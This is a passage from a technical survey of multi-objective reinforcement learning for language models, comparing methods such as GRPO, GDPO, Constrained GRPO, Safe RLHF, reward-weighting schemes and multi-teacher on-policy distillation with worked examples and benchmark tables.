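| Ant | 3 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 3.65 | 10⁷ |
| Humanoid | 2 | 2.08 | 1.98 | 4.03 | 10⁵ |
| Building heating | 9 | 6.38 | 4.29 | 7.77 | 10³¹ |

D³PO had the highest hypervolume on every task, but the size of its lead again depends on the measure. On the building task, its hypervolume was 22% higher than C-MORL's, but its expected utility (the average weighted return over many preferences) was less than 2% higher. With nine objectives, improving each by just over 2% raises hypervolume by 22%. D³PO's lead on the humanoid task is more substantial, because its expected utility was also about 50% higher than the best competitor's.

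The step limit probably affected the ranking. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, the original experiments with C-MORL and an older method, PG-MORL, used six to eight times as many steps as their papers state, because each of several parallel processes ran for the full stated number. D³PO's results therefore show that it does well with limited experience, but C-MORL might close some of the gap with more steps.

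D³PO still maximises a weighted sum, so it cannot find trade-offs on the concave parts of a Pareto front. Ambadkar and colleagues didn't compare it with MO-MPO or DiME, and none of their tasks has a safety threshold. But their results weaken the case that good trade-offs require separate policies, because D³PO gets large improvements with a single policy by using separate critics, rescaling and applying the weights later.

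## What goes wrong when language-model rewards are summed, and what do multipliers add?

When researchers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. They typically give separate rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a short enough response. They commonly add these rewards together and train the model on the total, often without a critic.

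The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often 4 to 16. The advantage of response j is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

A_j = (r_j − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within PPO's clipping limits. The group mean replaces the critic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory needed for another copy of the model, but makes a response's advantage depend entirely on the other responses to the same prompt.

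### Adding first or standardising first

With several rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of their sum discards information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDPO* with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response fails both tests and the second passes one, the sums are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both tests, the sums are 0 and 2. The gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, and the model gets no extra credit for passing the second test.

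Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results. A final step standardises the totals over the whole batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, the second response gets these advantages:

| First response passes | Second response passes | Add first (GRPO) | Standardise first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither test | one test | 0.71 | 0.71 |
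| neither test | both tests | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| one test | both tests | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| one test | the other test | 0 | 0 |

In larger groups, the order of the two steps can also change which response training favours. Suppose that two of four responses pass only the first test, one passes only the second, and one passes neither. GRPO gives the three responses that passed a test the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.37 to the two that passed the first test and 0.63 to the one that passed the second, because fewer responses in the group passed the second test.

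Even if each reward is standardised before summing, as in GDPO, the advantages can still cancel. Liu and colleagues describe three responses, of which two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so every sum is 1. They say that GDPO would still give non-zero advantages, but the standardised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, which add to zero for each response. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant sum.

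A simpler fix is to keep the sum and stop dividing by its standard deviation. In the two-response example, the advantages then become 0.5 for one passed test and 1 for two. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which the model calls software tools, none of the trained model's outputs on the benchmark had the correct format. This result weakens their explanation of why GDPO works. They stress that GDPO produces more distinct advantage values than GRPO, but GRPO without the division also does, and it did worse.

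Differences in scale may explain part of the gain. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, so correctness can easily dominate the sum. Standardising each reward before summing gives its advantage a weight proportional to 1/σ_k, where σ_k is the reward's spread within the group. For small updates, MO-MPO with equal radii uses the same kind of weight, but measures the spread over the whole batch. GDPO therefore gets much of the effect of separate improved policies without computing them.

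### How much GDPO improves training

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on tool calling, five times with each method. GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% on the 3-billion-parameter model. The share of outputs in the correct format rose from 76.3% to 80.7% on the smaller model and from 81.6% to 82.2% on the larger one.

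They also trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives the results in per cent on AIME, the hardest of the five test sets:

| Model | Correct, before training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long, before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
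| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GRPO and GDPO both shortened responses greatly and lost some accuracy, but GDPO lost less. Across five test sets and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is true for length but not for accuracy.

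The pattern was similar in programming. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate on the test cases was 1 to 3 percentage points higher. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses on all four test sets.

Standardising the rewards still doesn't give the designer reliable control over priorities. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a model being able to learn to write less much faster than to solve harder problems. Changing the reward worked better than changing the weight. When a response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above its score before training,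 with 12.3% of responses too long. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long.

### Multipliers before GRPO

A designer who knows how many incorrect or harmful responses are acceptable can set a threshold instead of a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, which applied Lagrangian training to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model learns to predict people's judgements of responses, and its predictions serve as the reward. They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because refusing to explain how to become a serial killer is less helpful than explaining it, but also less harmful. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model's output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

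Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the expected cost and adjusted a multiplier during training. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. But because harmless responses have negative costs, a very safe response can offset a harmful one in the average.

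Later work addresses several weaknesses of this approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee, missing from Safe RLHF, of how likely the finished model is to meet its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the known problem that multiplier updates may work well only on average over many rounds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation.

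Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead used multipliers to avoid over-optimising reward models. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and raising its score past a certain point makes the text worse. Moskovitz and colleagues found that, with several reward models, these points depend on how strongly the models correlate. They therefore set thresholds to keep each model's score within the range where it still reflects human judgement, and used the multipliers to weight the models.

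A smooth squashing function limited their multipliers to values between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this function made the multipliers slow to change, so they stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints. Clipping them at −1 and 1 instead avoided the delay.

### The weight a multiplier really has

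*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines multipliers with GRPO. Each cost is 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the threshold d_k is the permitted rate of violations, and safe responses can't accumulate negative cost. The multipliers λ_k and the reward's weight λ_R always sum to 1.

The obvious way to combine the two methods is to compute S = λ_R R − Σ_k λ_k C_k for each response and then standardise S within the group. Let Z_R and Z_k be the standardised reward and costs, σ_R and σ_k their spreads within the group, and σ_S the spread of S. Since R differs from its mean by σ_R Z_R, and C_k from its mean by σ_k Z_k, the advantage is

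A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − Σ_k (λ_k σ_k/σ_S) Z_k.

The effective weight of cost k is therefore λ_k σ_k/σ_S instead of λ_k, and σ_S depends on all the multipliers. If a reward and two costs are uncorrelated and have equal spreads and equal weights, each has an effective weight of 0.58. Tripling the first cost's weight raises its effective weight to only 0.90 and lowers the other two effective weights to 0.30.

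Within a single group, the reward and the second cost shrink by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. But σ_S differs from group to group. If the first cost varies mainly in groups where the second also varies, then across the whole batch, raising the first multiplier shrinks the second cost's signal more than the reward's.

The distortion is worst when only one component varies within a group. If no response earns the reward and only one cost differs between responses, then σ_S = λ_k σ_k and the effective weight is 1, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1.

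Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each cost first and apply the multipliers afterwards:

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ_k λ_k Z_k.

The effective weights are now the multipliers. Raising one still lowers the others, because they must add up to 1, but the shared divisor no longer lowers them further.

However, this update no longer follows the exact Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. One unit of cost k is now weighted by λ_k/σ_k, which changes from group to group. In a group of eight, breaking a rule lowers a response's advantage by about 3λ_k if one response breaks it, but by 2λ_k if four do. The threshold still applies to the raw violation rate, because the multiplier is updated from that rate. But the duality results for Lagrangian training don't carry over directly, so a model that meets its limits may not earn the highest reward those limits allow.

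### Constrained GRPO in a grid, a car and a classroom

In the first test, an agent must reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent's battery runs down unless it stops to recharge. Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1% each for stepping on lava and for letting the battery fall below a tenth of its charge. With summed rewards, both rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With standardisation first, the rates rose towards their limits, and learning was steadier over five runs.

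The formula suggests why. The agent earns its reward only at the goal, so early in training many groups must have no successful attempts. In those groups, differences in lava visits determine the whole advantage, however small the lava multiplier. Training with fixed weights supports this explanation. When the rewards were summed before standardisation, a lava weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, whereas when they were standardised first, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased.

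In the second test, a model with 3 billion parameters plans four seconds of driving from a traffic scene. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any scene in which the car causes a collision, leaves the road area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Constrained GRPO sets a limit of 1% on each of the first three. Stage one uses real scenes, and stage two uses synthetic scenes that require the car to correct its course. The last three columns are for stage one:

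| Method | Stage one | Stage two | No collision caused | Within road area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed rewards | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

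Standardising first gave the best score in stage one, but PPO-Lagrangian, which trains a critic, caused far fewer collisions in that stage and scored higher in stage two. Neither method reached 99% on both collisions and road area in these test scenes. A designer mainly concerned with collisions would have reason to choose PPO-Lagrangian, even though its car makes less progress.

In stage one, using multipliers made more difference than the order of standardising and summing the rewards. Standardising first, with fixed weights tuned to the model's initial behaviour, scored 0.623, below the model's 0.651 before reinforcement learning. Replacing the fixed weights with multipliers raised the score to 0.774, while summing first with multipliers scored 0.743. The order mattered more in stage two, where standardising first scored 0.516 and summing first scored 0.436.

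During training with summed rewards, the road-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but the car's progress kept increasing and it never met the road-area target. The cause may be the reverse of the problem in the grid. If all the plans in a group stay on the road, or all leave it, they all have the same cost, so dividing by σ_S restores the progress reward to full strength, however small its weight.

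The third test uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Brevity is the reward, and correctness, format and giving an integer as the answer are constraints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average length in tokens for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Method | 1.5B correct | 1.5B length | 3B correct | 3B length | 7B correct | 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4 | 347 | 64.2 | 753 | 89.1 | 328 |
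| GDPO | 62.9 | 297 | 77.0 | 330 | 76.8 | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed rewards | 64.0 | 247 | 75.1 | 335 | 73.1 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 71.2 | 293 | 80.2 | 350 | 88.7 | 257 |

Constrained GRPO's clearest gain over GDPO is on the smallest model, where it was 8 percentage points more accurate with answers of about the same length. On the largest model it was 12 points more accurate, but its answers were twice as long, so the two methods ended at different trade-offs between accuracy and length. GDPO has no threshold to prevent it from trading correctness for brevity. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO on the largest model, but it gave longer answers and requires a critic.

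### Rewards that rarely vary

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their standardised values are zero, and the group teaches the model nothing about that reward. If a response passes a test with probability p, a group of G responses is informative with probability

1 − p^G − (1−p)^G.

If each response passes with probability 0.5, 88% of groups of four contain both passes and failures, but if that probability is 0.99, only 4% do. This matters for safety limits because at a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation.

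Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, measure the consequence. After standardisation, the squared advantages in an informative group always add up to G − 1. A reward's total signal in a batch is therefore proportional to π_k, the share of groups in which it varies. To equalise the signals, their method, DARA, multiplies each reward's advantages by

√(π_max/π_k),

where π_max is the share for the reward that varies most often. In the example with groups of four, a test with a 99% pass rate gets 4.7 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. Their mathematics experiments cap this factor at 5.

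MO-MPO makes nearly the same correction automatically, because it uses each objective's spread across the whole batch. When an objective varies equally in a fraction π_k of states and is constant in the rest, its batch-wide spread is √π_k times its spread in the states where it varies. Dividing by the batch-wide spread therefore strengthens the signal in those states by a factor of 1/√π_k. GDPO loses this correction because it standardises within each group.

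DARA mainly speeds up learning. When Zheng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to stay within 4,000 tokens, compliance reached 99% after 50 to 56 steps with DARA and 142 with GDPO. At step 50, 6.8% of GDPO's test responses were over the limit. The DARA version that strengthens both positive and negative advantages reduced this to 1.1%, but its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than GDPO's. The version that strengthens only positive advantages had 3.7% over the limit and slightly higher accuracy than GDPO. On Qwen3-4B, however, plain GRPO produced the most responses that were both correct and short enough.

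In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the opposite for rewards that the model has almost mastered. They regard the remaining small differences as noise, which standardising magnifies. Suppose four responses score 0.95, 1.05, 1 and 1 on a nearly mastered reward, and only the first succeeds on a harder one. In GDPO, the first response's success adds 1.73, but its slightly low score on the other reward subtracts 1.41, for a total of 0.32. The second response totals 0.84, so it ranks above the first despite failing on the harder reward.

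SAW addresses this by weighting each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean over the batch. For a pass-or-fail test with pass rate p, this is √((1−p)/p), which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.1 at 99%. SAW therefore gives a test with a 99% pass rate a tenth of the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, whereas DARA would give it nearly five times the weight. Both methods favour tests that the model rarely passes.

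Which is better depends on whether the remaining differences in reward are real or noise. If another language model grades the responses, a gap of 0.05 may well be noise. If the reward checks a format or a safety rule, every remaining failure is real, and a designer who has to reduce violations from 2% to 1% needs the signal that SAW weakens. Direct evidence is limited. Zheng and colleagues compared DARA with DVAO, which weights rewards by their spread within each group and so, like SAW, gives less weight to those that rarely vary. On tool calling, DARA's symmetric version was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than DVAO with the smaller model. With the larger model, the two methods were level.

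The gains He and colleagues report for SAW are mostly modest. On tool calling, it raised the accuracy of GRPO and GDPO by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. On summaries scored out of 20, it raised GRPO from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO from 18.8 to 19.1. It slowed each training step by less than 3%, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the individual rewards made each step more than two and a half times as long. On the larger tool-calling model, GDPO trailed GRPO by 0.7 points.

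### When one objective falls as the others rise

Even with a strong signal from every reward, improving the total can make one objective worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for this. They consider the same reweighting as in MPO, with s for a response's combined score and η for a small step size, the inverse of the temperature. To a first approximation, the expected value of reward m changes by

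η · Cov(r_m, s), averaged over prompts.

A reward therefore rises if responses with a high combined score also tend to score higher on that reward. For a weighted sum, the covariance between reward r_m and the combined score is Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j). Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance with brevity of −0.06. If both weights are 1, accuracy's covariance with the combined score is −0.02, so accuracy falls even though it is part of that score. Accuracy rises only if its weight is more than 1.5 times that of brevity.

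Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards, including fixed weights and Lagrangian training, but not GDPO. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. On a set of mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, 19 of 30 runs showed interference. Accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19, and 18 of them used one of two Qwen2.5 models. GRPO's clipping made little difference: 21 of 30 runs with it showed interference.

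The other rewards caused most of the decline, since Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone and at 35.9% when trained on all three rewards. The rewards also interfered with each other outside mathematics. In programming, the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and left out most of the content.

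Lagrangian training helped but did not prevent the problem. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it and another established method finished with the highest accuracy of any method, around 44%. Accuracy still fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak, though, and responses were three to four times as long as with Lu and Jiang's own method. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only fixed weights led to interference. Lu and Jiang link such differences between models partly to how much probability a model already gives the best response.

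The COVER method raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target, and never lowers it. With a high target for accuracy, this raised final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 35.8% to 43.5%, but the score for brevity fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so part of the gain may simply come from weighting accuracy more heavily.

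The covariance is also an unreliable warning of decline. It was negative on 42% of prompts for helpfulness, which declined in a test of instruction following. But it was almost never negative for accuracy in mathematics, which fell from 50% to 36%, or for summary content, which declined even with COVER. The condition describes a single small update, and a decline over hundreds of updates can begin while nearly every covariance is still positive.

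## What happens when language models are trained one reward at a time and then distilled?

Even with standardised rewards and multipliers, a single training run still combines every objective in each update. Developers can instead train a separate teacher model for each reward or domain, then train one student model to imitate all the teachers.

### How the student learns from its own text

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher generates responses and the student trains on them as ordinary examples. But when the student is used, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and may end up in situations that the examples never covered.

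On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the responses, and the teacher reports how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Token y_t then has the advantage

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. Averaged over the student's choices, −A_t is KL(student‖teacher), which researchers call the reverse KL. The forward KL is KL(teacher‖student).

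Distillation gives the student much more information from each response it writes than a reward for the whole response would, because the teacher supplies a number for every token instead of one number for hundreds of tokens.

### One teacher per prompt

Most developers use the method to merge domains. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained three teachers with reinforcement learning, for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student started from the same model. Each prompt went to the teacher for its domain, so the teachers never disagreed about the same response. Ma and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the level of the teachers:

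| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from three teachers | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.88 |
| Adding up the teachers' weight changes | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on responses the teachers wrote | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the teachers' weights | 0.33 |

Xiaomi used the same procedure for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models merged this way. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model merged from expert models for software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge.

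These models show that distillation can combine skills, but they provide little evidence about trade-offs between rewards. A mathematics prompt has no software-engineering reward, so the two rewards don't conflict on any single prompt. The domains compete only indirectly, through the network weights they share.

### Several teachers for the same prompt

The case closest to multi-objective control is a prompt to which several rewards apply at once. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, train one teacher per reward and have all of them score every response. With two rewards, the procedure is:

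1. Train two teachers from the same starting model with GDPO, the method that standardises each reward before adding them. One teacher uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the other 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Freeze the teachers and let the student write responses. At each position, each teacher returns its 16 most likely next tokens and their probabilities.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities with equal weights, and keep the 16 largest entries as the target p_mix.
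4. Update the student to reduce L_GDPO + λ Σ_t KL(p_mix‖π_student), where L_GDPO is the GDPO loss with equal weights on both rewards and λ is 1.

The teachers specialise only partly, because each still gets some credit for the other reward. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping 16 tokens preserved about 99.4% of the teachers' probability.

Averaging the teachers' probabilities works well when one teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token and the other spreads its probability over many. If the format teacher gives an opening tag a probability of 0.98 and the accuracy teacher gives it 0.05, the average is about 0.52. A student that matches this average will write the tag every time if it always picks the most likely token, but will leave it out nearly half the time if it samples. Wang and colleagues tested their models by picking the most likely token, so their results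 may overstate how completely the student learned both behaviours.

### Tool calling: a large gain that one teacher also achieved

Their first task is tool calling, with accuracy and format rewards on the same scales as in the original GDPO experiments. The table gives the percentage of responses in the correct format and the sum of the two average rewards for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Method | 1.5B format | 1.5B total | 3B format | 3B total |
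|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.0 | 1.787 | 97.5 | 2.758 |
| GDPO | 8.8 | 1.849 | 97.5 | 2.728 |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.2 | 1.791 | 95.0 | 2.745 |
| Format teacher | 97.5 | 2.746 | 97.2 | 2.712 |
| SMOPD | 97.5 | 2.740 | 97.5 | 2.738 |

On the smaller model, SMOPD raised format compliance from GDPO's 8.8% to 97.5%, and nearly all of its 48% gain in total reward came from format. Wang and colleagues say GDPO fails because most groups contain no correctly formatted responses, so the format reward seldom produces a signal. Putting 90% of the weight on format gives the few informative groups more influence on training.

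But that change of weights was enough without any merging. The format teacher scored 2.746, slightly above the student's 2.740, and its accuracy reward was also slightly higher. A developer who cared about this score could have stopped after training one teacher. On the larger model, which had no format problem to solve, plain GRPO had the highest total.

Merging helped on one of two further benchmarks. On API-Bank, the smaller SMOPD model made 87.1% of tool calls correctly, compared with 83.6% for GDPO and 80.2% for the format teacher. On BFCL, it scored 70.7%, below GDPO's 72.6%.

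The training setup may also partly explain GDPO's 8.8% format score. In the original GDPO experiments on tool calling, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, though on a different test set. The results in the table above come from only 80 prompts, so each response changes the format score by 1.25 percentage points.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The second task is a better test of merging because the rewards conflict. One reward model scores helpfulness and the other scores harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained the teachers for this task with milder weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The table gives the average of the two scores over three sets of prompts. GD²PO is a variant of GDPO that discards responses that score above average on one reward and below average on the other.

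| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.607 | 5.425 | 5.461 |
| GDPO | 5.598 | 5.498 | 5.583 |
| GD²PO | 5.650 | 5.571 | 5.605 |
| Helpful teacher | 5.511 | 5.500 | 5.308 |
| Harmless teacher | 5.620 | 5.522 | 5.242 |
| SMOPD | 5.669 | 5.646 | 5.590 |

SMOPD did best on both Qwen models and came just behind GD²PO on the Llama model. It beat both of its teachers overall on all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the student scored 5.115 for helpfulness and 6.176 for harmlessness. The helpful teacher scored 5.153 and 5.848, and the harmless teacher 4.865 and 6.179, so the student nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's own objective.

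The ranking is less certain than it appears. The same reward models trained the students and then scored them, so over-optimisation may have inflated the scores. The margins are also small, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

Further runs on Qwen2.5-7B separate the contributions of distillation and the reward term:

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward term only (GDPO) | 5.498 |
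| Distillation only | 5.544 |
| Distillation and reward term | 5.639 |
| The same, with reverse KL | 5.563 |

Distillation alone barely beat the better teacher. Wang and colleagues show why the reward term adds more. Once the student matches the average of the teachers, the gradient of the distillation loss is zero, but the reward term still has a gradient unless that average is already a local optimum for the rewards.

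Conversely, distillation can make the reward term useful. Token-by-token supervision from the teachers on format can raise the student's pass rate until most groups contain both passes and failures, and the format reward can then raise it further.

Teachers and rewards can also disagree. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) reports that teachers may discourage a student's correct responses and encourage incorrect ones. It proposes dropping responses for which the teacher's overall score and the outcome reward point in opposite directions. SMOPD keeps these responses, so the two parts of its loss conflict.

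Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the more confident teacher, or to the teacher whose reward the student was failing on, but this made little difference. Equal weights were best for tool calling, and on safety the only clear win for an adaptive version was 5.651 against 5.646.

### What separates this from MO-MPO

SMOPD resembles MO-MPO and its successor DiME in that it averages policies instead of scores. But MO-MPO computes each improved policy from the current one at every update and discards it afterwards, whereas SMOPD trains its teachers to completion, freezes them and merges them once.

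This changes what a mixture weight means. In DiME, any imbalance between the weights applies again at every update, so the favoured behaviour ends up with more than its share of the mixture. If two frozen teachers always behaved differently and had shares of 83% and 17%, distillation alone would reproduce exactly those shares, but it would not search for a better compromise between the two behaviours.

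There is also no KL radius to limit how far a finished teacher can differ from the student. The teacher's influence depends on its training and on how heavily it concentrates probability on certain tokens, as well as on the mixture weight.

The merge also has no safety threshold. SMOPD's reward term favours harmless responses, but its weight stays the same however many harmful responses the student produces. Because the target is an average, the harmless teacher alone cannot rule out a token to which the helpful teacher gives a high probability.

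Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, replace the average with a fixed order of priorities. In their mathematics experiments, correctness comes first, then the quality of the reasoning, then brevity. A response with a wrong answer goes to the teacher for mathematical ability. A correct but long-winded response goes to the teacher for brevity if its reasoning is at least as good as the average for its group. A response that passes every check needs no correction.

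The brevity teacher might still make the student more likely to produce tokens to which the mathematics teacher gives low probability. Before each update, the algorithm therefore compares the changes that the two teachers would make to the student's next-token probabilities and removes the part of the brevity teacher's change that opposes the mathematics teacher's.

With two teachers, the student kept all the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in brevity. With four teachers, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. That result supports using explicit priorities rather than fixed weights, but the priority order is not a safety limit, because the method doesn't control how often the finished model fails its top-priority check. For continuous scores, a response fails the check only if it falls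 below its group's average, so the standard shifts as the student changes.

### Beam's two experts

Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, using separate teachers for safety and capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agentic expert, trained for reasoning, coding and tool use, and an alignment expert, trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Reflection first trained the student with ordinary fine-tuning on both experts' training data and on responses the experts generated. It then used on-policy distillation, with the teachers' probabilities as the only reward.

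Mathematics, coding and search prompts went only to the agentic expert, and safety and conversation prompts only to the alignment expert. For instruction following and long documents, a random draw chose between the two experts with equal probability for each response. For some tool-use tasks, the split was 60 to 40 in favour of the agentic expert.

On the shared tasks, Beam's loss is, on average over the random draws, a weighted sum of the reverse KLs to the two experts. By the identity given earlier for averages and products, a geometric mean of the experts' probabilities minimises this sum. Unlike a teacher in SMOPD, either expert can therefore nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. Safety prompts don't benefit from this, because only one expert scores them.

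The student scored close to its teachers and sometimes above them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, it scored 67.1%, compared with 62.2% for the agentic expert, but on DeepSWE it scored 40.2%, below the expert's 43.4%. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, it scored 79.3%, compared with 77.3% for the alignment expert.

Safety behaviour changed during the merge. In reinforcement learning, the alignment expert's rate of refusing harmful requests had risen by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones had fallen by 10.5%. During the merge, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the merge undid more than half of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in answers to harmless requests.

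Many developers would welcome that exchange, but nobody chose it. The student may have copied the alignment expert imperfectly, or training on other tasks may have changed its behaviour. The shift did not come from averaging two teachers on safety prompts, because the alignment expert was the only teacher for those. Training with a threshold on harmful answers could have responded to the drop in refusals. Beam's merge had no such mechanism, and the change showed up only when the merged model was tested.

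Reflection also tested for what it calls "split-braining", in which the student acts like one expert or the other depending on the style of the prompt. Putting hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations did not significantly reduce performance. However, while building these tests, the researchers found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format. The models needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert.

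### When teachers drift too far apart

Beam's preliminary fine-tuning brought the student close to its teachers before the merge. This matters because a teacher can only score text the student writes, and its probabilities give little usable guidance if the two would continue that text in very different ways.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, measured this distance by comparing the 32 most likely next tokens of teacher and student. They trained six specialists from one model with large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. At the start of distillation, the specialists' overlap with the student ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception. Standard multi-teacher distillation recovered only 30.0% of the specialists' average gain over the starting model. On agentic business tasks, the student was worse after distillation than before.

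Their own procedure starts from an average of the weights of the original model and all six specialists. It trains on prompts that a specialist solves and the original model doesn't, gives every teacher equal weight in the loss, and adds a frozen copy of the averaged model as a further teacher to prevent forgetting. This recovered 91.3% of the gain, and a short second stage for lagging skills raised the figure to 97.0%. Changing one part of the first stage at a time gave these results:

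| Change | Gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Random prompts | 77.4 |
| Start from the original model | 71.4 |
| No frozen copy among the teachers | 60.8 |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7 |
| Forward KL instead of reverse KL | 44.6 |

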